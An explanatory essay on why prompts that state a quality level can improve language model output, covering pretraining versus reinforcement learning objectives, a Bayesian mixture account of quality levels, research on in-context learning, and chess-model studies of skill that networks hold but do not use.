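# Asking language models for good performance: imitation, goals and prompts as elicitation

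## What does it mean to ask a language model for good performance?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and generates text by sampling from them. People direct it with a prompt, the text they give it. A prompt can describe the quality of the answer as well as the task, for instance by asking for a correct solution or telling the model that it is an expert. Andrej Karpathy (2023) argued for such prompts in *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May, on a slide titled "Condition on good performance". He wrote that language models "don't want to succeed" but "want to imitate" training sets in which the quality of the work varies widely, and added, "You want to succeed, and you should ask for it." The slide gives two sample prompts, "You are a leading expert on this topic" and "Pretend you have IQ 120".

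In the talk, Karpathy called this an almost psychological quirk. For example, the training data might contain a student's completely wrong solution to a physics question and an expert's correct one. A model trained on both can produce either, and by default it imitates the whole range. If the user asks for a strong solution, the model no longer has to "hedge its probability mass on low quality solutions". The word "condition" in the slide's title comes from probability theory, where it means narrowing a distribution to the cases that fit some information. Here the information is that the work is good. Karpathy also warned against asking for too much. A prompt that claims an IQ of 400 may resemble nothing in the training data, or it may resemble science fiction, and the model may start to role-play.

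### From predicting text to answering questions

The argument rests on how developers build these models. They begin with a very large collection of text. Meta's mixture for its LLaMA model, for example, combined web pages with code from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Software cuts this text into tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of a word. The model reads a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020) a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have had a slightly higher probability. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To write, the finished model picks a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to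 the text and repeats.

This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. A base model continues documents. If asked to write a poem about bread and cheese, it may respond with more requests of the same sort, since a list of writing exercises is a plausible document. It is much more likely to write the poem if given the opening "Here is a poem about bread and cheese". Users of base models therefore learned to phrase their tasks as the beginnings of documents. A quality statement is any part of a prompt that describes how good the work is or should be. Including one makes the beginning suggest a document of a certain standard.

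Most people never use a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which had three steps in Karpathy's 2023 account. First, contractors wrote ideal responses to tens of thousands of prompts, and developers continued training the model to predict tokens, now on this small, carefully written dataset. Next, people ranked several responses to the same prompt, and developers trained a separate reward model to score responses consistently with these rankings. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

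Pretraining's share of training has fallen since 2023, when Karpathy put it at 99% of the computing work. In extracts quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy's review of 2025 describes reinforcement learning on rewards that can be checked automatically, as in maths and code puzzles, as a new major stage of training. He credits this stage with most of that year's progress, when models stayed about the same size but reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. But his short essay *The space of minds* (November 2025) still treats the imitation of human text as the layer onto which "everything else gets bolted". The 2023 slide therefore fits a base model well but a current assistant only in part.

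### Two objectives

Pretraining and reinforcement learning optimise different quantities. Write p(text) for the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. Pretraining minimises

the average, over the training text, of −log p(text).

As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain, the optimal base model under this objective is one whose probabilities match those of the training distribution. The penalty −log p is close to zero for text that the model treats as nearly certain, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model therefore pays heavily for ruling out anything that the collection contains, bad work included. Reinforcement learning maximises

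the average, over the model's own outputs, of reward(text).

This average is taken over what the model writes, so covering the range of what people wrote does not in itself raise it. If one answer earns the highest reward, giving that answer every time maximizes the average.

A toy case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a collection consists of sums, that 30% of them have wrong answers, and that nothing in the surrounding text shows which. Let w be the probability that the model writes a wrong answer. Leaving aside which wrong answer it writes, its average penalty is

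−0.7 log(1 − w) − 0.3 log w.

With natural logarithms, this penalty is lowest at w = 0.3, where it is 0.61. A model that adds almost perfectly, with w = 0.01, has a penalty of 1.39, more than twice as large. If the model instead gets one point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, its expected reward is 1 − w, which is highest at w = 0. A perfect imitator therefore gets 30% of the sums wrong even if it can add, and it would be a worse imitator if it got fewer wrong.

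The 30% figure applies when the software picks answers at random according to the model's probabilities. If it always picks the most probable answer instead, it will always give the right one, which has a probability of 70%. This fails when a mistake is more common in the training text than the truth.

A language model could plausibly write a wrong sum "even if it can add". In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models during three-digit addition. The classifiers could recover the correct sum whether or not the model's written answer was correct. A wrong written answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the right one internally, though the experiment does not show that imitation caused the errors.

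Real models are not perfect imitators either. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, came close to building the toy case. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct version's share of the probability that a model gave to the correct version and all the wrong versions that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely matched frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. (Comparing the correct version only with the one error that the model had seen would have given 77.6%, but that figure flatters the model, which spreads its probability over many possible errors.)

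When the errors in the main experiment all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov traced the shortfall below 50% to the wrong answers being slightly shorter. Training did not correct this systematic mistake. But when a different false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a derivation, the largest of these models favored the correct version 55.6% of the time, so consistency alone does not determine whether a model prefers the correct answer. I expect this toy experiment to describe shared misconceptions better than random typing errors, though its models are tiny by commercial standards.

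For full-size models, Kalai and colleagues list copying errors from training data as one of several causes of false answers. They also prove that a well-trained base model will make certain errors even if its training text contains none. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Asking for quality cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, which limits what Karpathy's advice could achieve even if the reasoning behind it is right.

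"Want" here is shorthand for what training rewards, not a claim about the model's feelings or internal computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who dwell on next-token prediction confuse the process that shaped a model with what the model is doing. It draws an analogy to the human brain, which evolution shaped for survival and reproduction. Someone adding up a restaurant bill is not, in any useful sense, trying to reproduce. "Succeed" needs similar care, because a reward counts only what its designers chose to count. Kalai and colleagues point out that most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure, even though this is often unhelpful to the user.

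### The experiment behind the advice

Karpathy's evidence in the talk was a comparison of prompts from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022). Earlier work had found that a model solved far more word problems if its answer began with "Let's think step by step." Zhou and colleagues searched automatically for a better opening. They had a model answer questions with the old opening, discarded every answer that reached a wrong result, and then searched for a sentence starting with "Let's" that made the remaining reasoning as probable as possible. The best sentence they found was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..."

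This is conditioning in a very literal form, since the search looks for the words after which correct work is most probable. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, Zhou and colleagues list these results:

| Opening of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The sentence from the search | 82.0% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's be realistic and think step by step." | 70.8% |
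| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| No added opening | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, the model scored 10.4% with no added opening, 40.7% with the old sentence and 43.0% with the new one. The new sentence improved on the old one in six of the twelve tasks compared.

These numbers give Karpathy's reading only modest support. The sentence combines a request for steps with a request for correctness, and nearly all of the gain over no opening comes with the request for steps. The remaining 3.3 points on MultiArith might come from the closing clause, but the two sentences also differ in their other words, and the table has no version of the new sentence without its ending. Small changes in wording clearly affect the score for reasons unrelated to quality. Asking the model to be "realistic" lowers the score by about eight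 points, and so does asking it to think like a detective.

The experiment used a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so the model's response to a request for the right answer may come as much from post-training as from pretraining. Elsewhere in the paper, instructions that the search had found for InstructGPT worked much worse on GPT-3, and vice versa. The scores are also out of date. The largest effect in the table comes from a period before developers trained models to work through problems in steps without being prompted, as they do now.

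### Three kinds of quality statement

Karpathy's examples and the sentence from the search all ask for good work, but in different ways. A *target level* is a standard for the work, such as a score, a grade or "a correct solution". A *call for effort* asks for care or for the model's best attempt, without setting a standard. An *expert persona* describes the writer, as in "You are a leading expert on this topic". Prompts often combine these. "Pretend you have IQ 120" includes a score, as a target level can, but the score describes a person rather than the work. In the sentence from the search, "to be sure" is a call for effort and "the right answer" is a target level.

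The distinction matters because, on the imitation argument, a quality statement can help only as far as the training text links such words to better work. We have no reason to expect that link to be equally strong for all three kinds of statement. A mark on an essay directly describes its quality, while a plea to do one's best appears on good and bad exam papers alike. An expert's title is associated with accuracy, but also with a certain vocabulary and tone, and a model could pick up the tone without the accuracy.

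Zhou and colleagues incidentally found examples of the last two, an expert persona and a call for effort, when they searched for prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer with a common falsehood. One of the ten prompts that scored best for informative answers was "You are an expert on everything." It produced answers that were both true and informative on 41% of the test questions. Two prompts that told the model to answer to the best of its ability reached 41% and 44%. All three did better than a human-written prompt, which reached about 30%, but so did a prompt to answer as if speaking to a five-year-old, which also reached 41%. The expert, effort and five-year-old prompts had all been selected for informativeness, so the comparison doesn't show how an expert persona or a call for effort would do against a plain question.

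## Why would a statement about quality change what an imitator writes?

An imitator has to match text that seldom states how good it is. A wrong answer on a physics forum usually isn't labelled as wrong, but how it continues depends a great deal on how well the writer knows physics. A model that predicts such text well must therefore infer its quality level, meaning the standard of work it belongs to, from the words so far. A quality statement in the prompt is further evidence of that level. Probability theory gives the effect this evidence should have on an ideal imitator, and real models can be compared with that ideal.

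### Averaging over quality levels

Write x for the task in the prompt, y for a possible answer and q for the quality level. For an ideal imitator, one whose probabilities match those of the training text exactly,

p(y|x) = sum over q of p(q|x) p(y|x,q).

The upright bar means "given". The weight p(q|x) is the share of texts beginning with x that belong to level q, and p(y|x,q) is how often those texts continue with y. The formula divides the training text into groups by level and adds them back together, so it holds for any model that matches the text, whatever happens inside the model. Only experiments can show whether a real network keeps something like a running estimate of q.

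Suppose that answers to a certain kind of physics question come at three levels. High-level work makes up 20% of them and is right 90% of the time. Middling work makes up 50% and is right half the time, and low-level work makes up 30% and is right 10% of the time. If the model samples its answers, its success rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The imitator gets 46% of the questions right, although it can also produce work that is right 90% of the time.

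### Adding a clue

Now put a quality statement c into the prompt, say "The following solution received full marks." Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

p(q|x,c) is proportional to p(c|q,x) p(q|x).

p(c|q,x) is the statement's likelihood, meaning how often texts at level q contain it. In this example, the likelihoods are 0.6 for high-level work, 0.2 for middling work and 0.1 for low-level work. Real phrases are far rarer, but only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the new weights. Multiplying each likelihood by the old weight for its level gives 0.12, 0.10 and 0.03. Dividing these by their sum, 0.25, gives new weights of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, and the success rate rises to 64%.

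The same reasoning applies to any other clue. Flawed work earlier in the prompt, such as a solution full of mistakes, is much more common in low-quality text, so it shifts the weights toward lower quality.

| Prompt contains the task and | Likelihoods (high, middling, low) | New weights | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | none | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 46% |
| a statement that tracks quality well | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.12 | 64% |
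| a statement that barely tracks quality | 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.24 | 50% |
| flawed work | 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.03, 0.34, 0.62 | 27% |
| flawed work and the good statement | 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.14, 0.45, 0.41 | 39% |

The last row multiplies the likelihoods of the two clues. This is correct only if, within each level, texts with flawed work are as likely as other texts to contain the statement. This assumption probably fails for real text. Visible mistakes under a claim of full marks might suggest a joke or an exercise in marking, which an imitator would then continue.

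### What the arithmetic predicts

A statement that is equally common at every level of quality, as a plea to do one's best may be, doesn't change the weights an imitator gives to those levels. A very rare phrase, such as Karpathy's IQ of 400, has a different problem. A real model has seen almost no text from which to learn how likely the phrase is at each level, so its response is hard to predict.

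Everything else in the prompt is also evidence, and it can outweigh the statement. In the example, adding the good statement to the flawed work raises success, but not to the 46% for the bare task. Before any clue, the odds of high-level against low-level work are 2 to 3. The statement multiplies them by 6 and the flawed work divides them by 12, so together they halve the odds, to 1 to 3. A chess player's earlier blunders or buggy code above a request should have the same kind of effect as the flawed work. The model's own first lines also become part of the text, so a bad beginning should make a bad ending more likely.

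A statement about quality also selects among the model's existing abilities without adding new ones. Even the strongest possible statement can only move all the weight to the high level, where the success rate is 90%.

Prompts may not be able to elicit everything that a network could in principle output. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target probabilities for the next token and searched for prompts that would make a model produce them. For some targets they found no prompt that worked, even when the search could use "soft" prompts, which are strings of numbers that need not correspond to any words. Targets taken from a language model's output were easier to reach than random ones, which is expected if prompts mostly select behavior the model already has. Random targets that put nearly all the probability on one token were also easy. This limit should therefore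 matter less for questions with a single short answer than for tasks that need a particular spread of answers.

A statement about quality helps less when the rest of the prompt or post-training already makes good work likely. If the weights start at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the success rate is already 80%, and the good statement raises it to 87%. That is a gain of 7 points, compared with 18 in the original example.

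Finally, a false boast can do harm. The update from Bayes' rule depends on where a phrase appears in the training text, whether or not the phrase is true there. Pages that call their author a world-leading authority could easily be worse than average. If a boast had likelihoods of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, it would lower success from 46% to 40%. A boast could also change the answer without changing the quality level, for example by bringing in the tone of advertising or of a story about a genius. The calculation so far leaves this out because it assumes that a statement affects the answer only through q. The general form of the last factor is p(y|x,q,c), which still includes the statement.

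### From hidden concepts to simulated authors

The mixture formula entered the study of prompting as an explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", for example, GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that every training document has a hidden concept that shapes all of it, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model has to infer the concept to predict the document, and it can also infer one from a prompt. Their formula is the one above, with concepts in place of quality levels.

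As the number of examples n in a prompt grows, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one provably changes in proportion to exp(n·r), where r measures how much better the wrong concept explains an average example. If r is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. The proof requires each example to carry enough information to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, which strings together unrelated examples in a way ordinary documents rarely do.

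Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. The networks answered more accurately when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, which left nothing to infer. It also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training text, which agrees with the prediction that a prompt adds no new abilities. However, these prompts consisted of examples of a task and never described the quality of a document, so applying the result to quality statements is an argument by analogy.

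*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) brought the idea closer to quality by making the author the hidden variable. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, including their contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity at the fifth statement identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

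The network as a whole therefore had no consistent view, although most of its articles did. It also didn't start each article with a fixed author. As Andreas points out, each token the model samples can add information about the author, which then constrains the rest of the text. This is how a bad beginning leads to a bad ending.

Andreas also describes an older experiment with real text. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. The network had learned a hidden variable from text alone because the variable helped with prediction, but that variable was the reviewer's opinion of the product, not the quality of the reviewer's writing.

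The closest example of a quality statement in Andreas's survey comes from TruthfulQA, which tests models on common falsehoods. TruthfulQA compared a standard prompt with one that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully. Truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, they fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts relevant to the test questions, so the change must have come from what the prompts suggested about the author or the kind of document. But the professor's prompt also included truthful answers to other questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from describing a careful author and how much from giving examples of careful work, which are different clues in the mixture formula.

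*Simulators* (2022), an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, gave the view its best-known name. It compares a model such as GPT-3 to a law of physics, which can carry forward any scene, and the characters in the text to objects in that scene. A simulated character can have any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". Andreas would probably agree with most of this, but the essay puts more weight on the gap between a character's aims and what happens next in the text. In fiction, an ambitious villain often fails because of an oversight, so a good predictor will write one in. A prompt that introduces a flawless genius could also produce a character who fails, because the plots of stories about such people often depend on their failure.

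### Do real networks update this way?

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can learn to do Bayesian inference under controlled conditions, when they are trained on the right problems. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on tasks where the exact Bayesian answer is known and memorizing the answers is impossible. The transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact answer, while a simpler type of network with the same capacity missed by orders of magnitude. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophy paper, warns against reading more into such work, noting that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

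Results from off-the-shelf language models are more mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of flips of a biased coin. The models started with wrong expectations but updated them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. If quality works the same way, a page of careless work in the prompt will affect what the model writes more than a sentence asking for care.

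Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested something closer to an author's character. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, up to 128 yes-or-no questions about what it would say, together with the answers that fit a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. They then measured how probable the model made the narcissist's answer to a new question. With N examples in the prompt, their formula is

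log-odds of the personality = b + γN^(1−α).

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a clue that multiplies the odds adds to the log-odds. The constant b is the model's leaning before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount. If every example counted as independent evidence, α would be zero, but the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. Repeated quality statements may behave similarly. An ideal imitator would discount them too, since a text that contains "expert" once is more likely to contain it again.

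The full formula also had a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior when these changes were made at strengths not used in the fitting. This is the best quantitative support for the Bayesian account in an ordinary language model, but Bigelow and colleagues estimated the starting odds from the behavior they wanted to explain instead of measuring them in the training data. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses, so its prediction for a single prompt could be far off.

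Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raise the most direct objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They considered data whose order carries no information, such as patient outcomes in a drug trial. Suppose a model has seen 50 patients and must predict another. It could answer at once or invent several more patients first. The invented patients contain no new information, so a Bayesian model's prediction should be the same on average either way. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial problems. Predictions held steady over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones in some settings, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

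The conclusion applies less to prose than to a list of patients, because the order of sentences matters in the text that a model imitates, and an ideal imitator should respond to it. The mixture account also doesn't need exact updating, as long as clues move the weights in roughly the right direction. But the drift arises when a model continues from its own output, as it does when it writes a long answer, so even if a quality statement sets the right weights at the start, those weights may shift as the answer goes on.

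Current models can update probabilities when someone sets the calculation as a problem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of protein, gave models the starting probabilities and the exact chances of each test result, and asked for updated probabilities. Without a reasoning step, the models' answers soon moved far from the correct ones, but when the models could reason first, their answers to the simpler version were almost exact. This is weak evidence about quality statements, because the test supplied the hypotheses and the numbers in the prompt. An imitator's estimate of quality has to come from patterns absorbed in training, and it has to affect the first token of the answer.

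Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, measured how language models updated their predictions without being asked to. Their prompts listed numbered positions with labels of 0 or 1. Most labels fitted a simple rule, under which the label is 1 from some position onwards. In one version of the prompt, the exceptions fitted a richer rule, under which the label later returns to 0. In the other, the exceptions fitted the simple rule equally badly but did not fit the richer rule either. Bayes' rule determines how far a model's predictions should differ between the two versions. With three exceptions, 14 versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made only 9% to 43% of that shift. Any Bayesian predictor that gave the richer rule a starting probability of at least 0.5% would have made more than 80% of it.

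Models may well respond more fully to clues about quality than to lists of labels, because lists of labels are an unusual kind of text, while good and bad writing appear throughout the pretraining data. If they don't, a statement about quality could have much less effect than it should. Suppose a model moves the log-odds between quality levels only a quarter as far as Bayes' rule requires. The good statement from the worked example would then raise success from 46% to about 50%, instead of to 64%. An ideal imitator would show the same small gain if the statement were only weakly related to quality. A small gain in an experiment could therefore mean either that the phrase is weak evidence of quality in the training text, or that it is strong evidence and the model makes too little use of it.

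## Can a model know more than its imitation of a weak player shows?

A model that produces weak work may not have worked out what good work requires, or it may have worked this out and still written something worse. The parameters are the same in both cases, so the difference lies in the network's internal activity as it produces a particular answer. A network *holds* a piece of knowledge if researchers can read it from that activity, and *uses* it if the knowledge affects the output. A model imitating weak work could hold much more than it uses, and its output would then be a poor guide to its ability.

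Chess suits this question because it has good measures of skill. Each player has an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to 3,000 for the best professionals. Chess engines, programs that play far better than any human, can also grade single moves by estimating how much each one changes the player's chance of winning. The website Lichess publishes games with the players' ratings, so researchers have plenty of good and bad play to train models on.

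### Inferring skill from the moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without ratings or rules, and the models learned only to predict the next character. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample of its play had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't reproducing memorized games.

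Karvonen examined these models with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label by multiplying each number in a network's internal activity by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test them on others. A probe does very little calculation, so if it predicts well, the information must already be in the network in an easily readable form. A probe can't show whether the network uses that information.

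The skill probe had to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, against 69.3% on a network of the same design with random parameters. Even a random network preserves some clues from the moves it receives, so the difference of about 21 points is a fair measure of what training added. The model was trained only to predict text, but it had learned to estimate the players' skill, which is the quality level in the mixture formula.

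To find out whether this estimate affected the model's moves, Karvonen averaged its internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a "skill vector", which Karvonen added to the model's activity, or subtracted from it, during play. The opponent was the engine Stockfish at its weakest level, rated about 1300. These are the larger model's scores, each over 5,000 games:

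| Starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Strong players don't begin a game with 20 random moves, so to a model that predicts transcripts, such an opening suggests weak players, just as flawed work suggested low quality in the earlier example. When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classed 99.4% of them as low-skill. This isn't decisive, because the probe had learned from human games and could choose between only two classes. The scores are better evidence, because the model faced the same kind of position with and without the vector, so awkward positions can't explain the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%. They may explain why the score stayed well below 69.6%.

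On normal boards, adding the vector gained less than 3 points. Karvonen suggests this is because the average rating in the training data, 1690, was higher than the model's own ability. The Elo formula supports this, since a score of 69.6% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1440. The model was already trained to imitate players better than itself, so there was little unused ability for the vector to bring out.

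These results show that the model could play better without further training. But adding the vector changes the network activity one would want to examine, so the results don't show what the network had computed while it was playing badly.

### Changing only the stated rating

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, built a network better suited to this question. They trained it on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move a human would make, including mistakes. Maia-2 receives the position and both players' ratings, sorted into 11 groups from below 1100 to 2000 and above. A researcher can therefore give it the same position twice and change only the stated rating.

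Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating, but switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating and stays with it at every rating above that. They define a blunder as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, which in an even position is roughly the effect of losing a pawn.

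They then asked whether the network holds less knowledge of the position at low ratings. They defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern a single square, for example whether an enemy piece there has more attackers than defenders. Others cover pins, king safety and forks, in which one piece attacks two valuable pieces at once. For each concept and rating, they trained a separate linear probe, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept so guessing would score 50%.

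The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. When Jiao and colleagues applied probes trained at the highest rating to the network's activity at the lowest, the probes still scored about 93%. The information is therefore still present at the lowest rating, in almost the same form.

This result is not very surprising. The concepts are simple facts about the board, such as which pieces are under attack. The network receives the full board at every rating, and Maia-2 uses the rating only after a first stage has processed the board. But the network seems to evaluate the position less well at low ratings. Tang and colleagues had already probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, and the probes recovered it more accurately at higher ratings. For concepts close to the rules, such as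 whether a player can capture the queen, accuracy stayed about the same across ratings. So a low rating probably leaves the simple facts intact but weakens the judgement that a strong player would base on them. Jiao and colleagues also note that their concepts leave out planning over several moves.

### Recovering the better move

The second half of *Playing Dumb* tests whether a better move can be recovered from the network's internal activity when it imitates low-rated players. Jiao and colleagues froze all of Maia-2 except the output layer, which turns the final internal state into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. They retrained a separate copy of this layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, teaching it to choose the best move at every rating.

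They also tried a gentler method, feature steering, which leaves all the parameters alone. For this they trained a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked out the features that best tracked a concept and amplified them while Maia-2 chose its move. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features instead. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in positions that it had not seen during retraining:

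| Stated rating | Original | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original column rises so steeply because Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest rating and right at its highest. The rating matters much less in ordinary positions, and Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move at most 22% of the time. The table therefore doesn't show how much a low rating weakens play in a typical game.

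The jump from 14.4% to 82.8% suggests that the low-rating states contained most of what the network needed to choose the best move. But retraining can also add new ability. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can look identical before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset), and that accuracy can rise afterwards in either case. They propose measuring how much predictive information the training writes into the parameters. By that standard, the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to determine how much of the 82.8% reflects ability the network already had.

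Jiao and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they retrained the output layer only on states from the highest rating, where Maia-2 already chose the best move in these positions. This version still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the improvement didn't depend on learning to correct low-rating states. In the second, they took output layers trained for one concept and tested them on positions selected for another. From the 1200–1399 band upwards, these layers did worse than the original, so retraining had not simply produced a stronger player.

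The results of both checks could have a less impressive explanation. Jiao and colleagues included a position in the set for a concept only if the best move dealt with that concept. If the concept is an underdefended enemy piece on e5, the best move will usually be to capture on e5. An output layer could find many of the best moves by learning to favor captures on that square. This preference would carry over from high-rating to low-rating states and do harm elsewhere, as the checks found. Steering also gives the model a hint, because the experimenters chose which concept to amplify and tuned the strength for each concept and rating.

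The experiment is therefore like telling a weak player to look at e5. Many weak players would then find the right move, because they know how the pieces attack and had only overlooked this case. On this reading, Maia-2 at a low rating contains the relevant information and can use it when it is made more prominent, but by default gives it too little weight. That is still a gap between having knowledge and using it. The steering figure of 42.7% seems the safer estimate of the gap's size, since steering doesn't train any part of Maia-2 and amplifying random features produced almost no improvement.

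### Does a higher rating change the computation?

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the successor model, Maia-3, which also takes a rating as input. Maia-3 has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which carry information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's score for a given move. The average layer number, weighted by each head's effect, shows how deep in the network the influential heads are.

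Litman repeated this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, using moves that fork the king and queen. The average depth rose at every step, by 0.88 layers in total for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. The fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating in these positions, so a switch to a different move can't explain the shift. Greater confidence can't explain it either, because the heads that affected blunders' scores also moved deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even though blunders became less probable as the rating rose.

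One head in an early layer had about the same effect on forks at every rating. Two later heads became four to eight times more influential for knight forks as the rating rose, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head does a simple job, such as finding pieces that might be forked, while the later ones work out the geometry of knight moves.

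This fits only part of the account in *Playing Dumb*. Simple facts may be available at every rating, as Jiao and colleagues found, while some of the specialized work built on them happens mainly at high ratings. At a low rating, the model would then have less information as well as use less of it. But removing a head measures only its influence on the move, and a late head could do the same calculation at a rating of 700 with little effect on the move. The probes don't settle this either, because they tested for forks already on the board, whereas Litman looked at forks that the next move would create.

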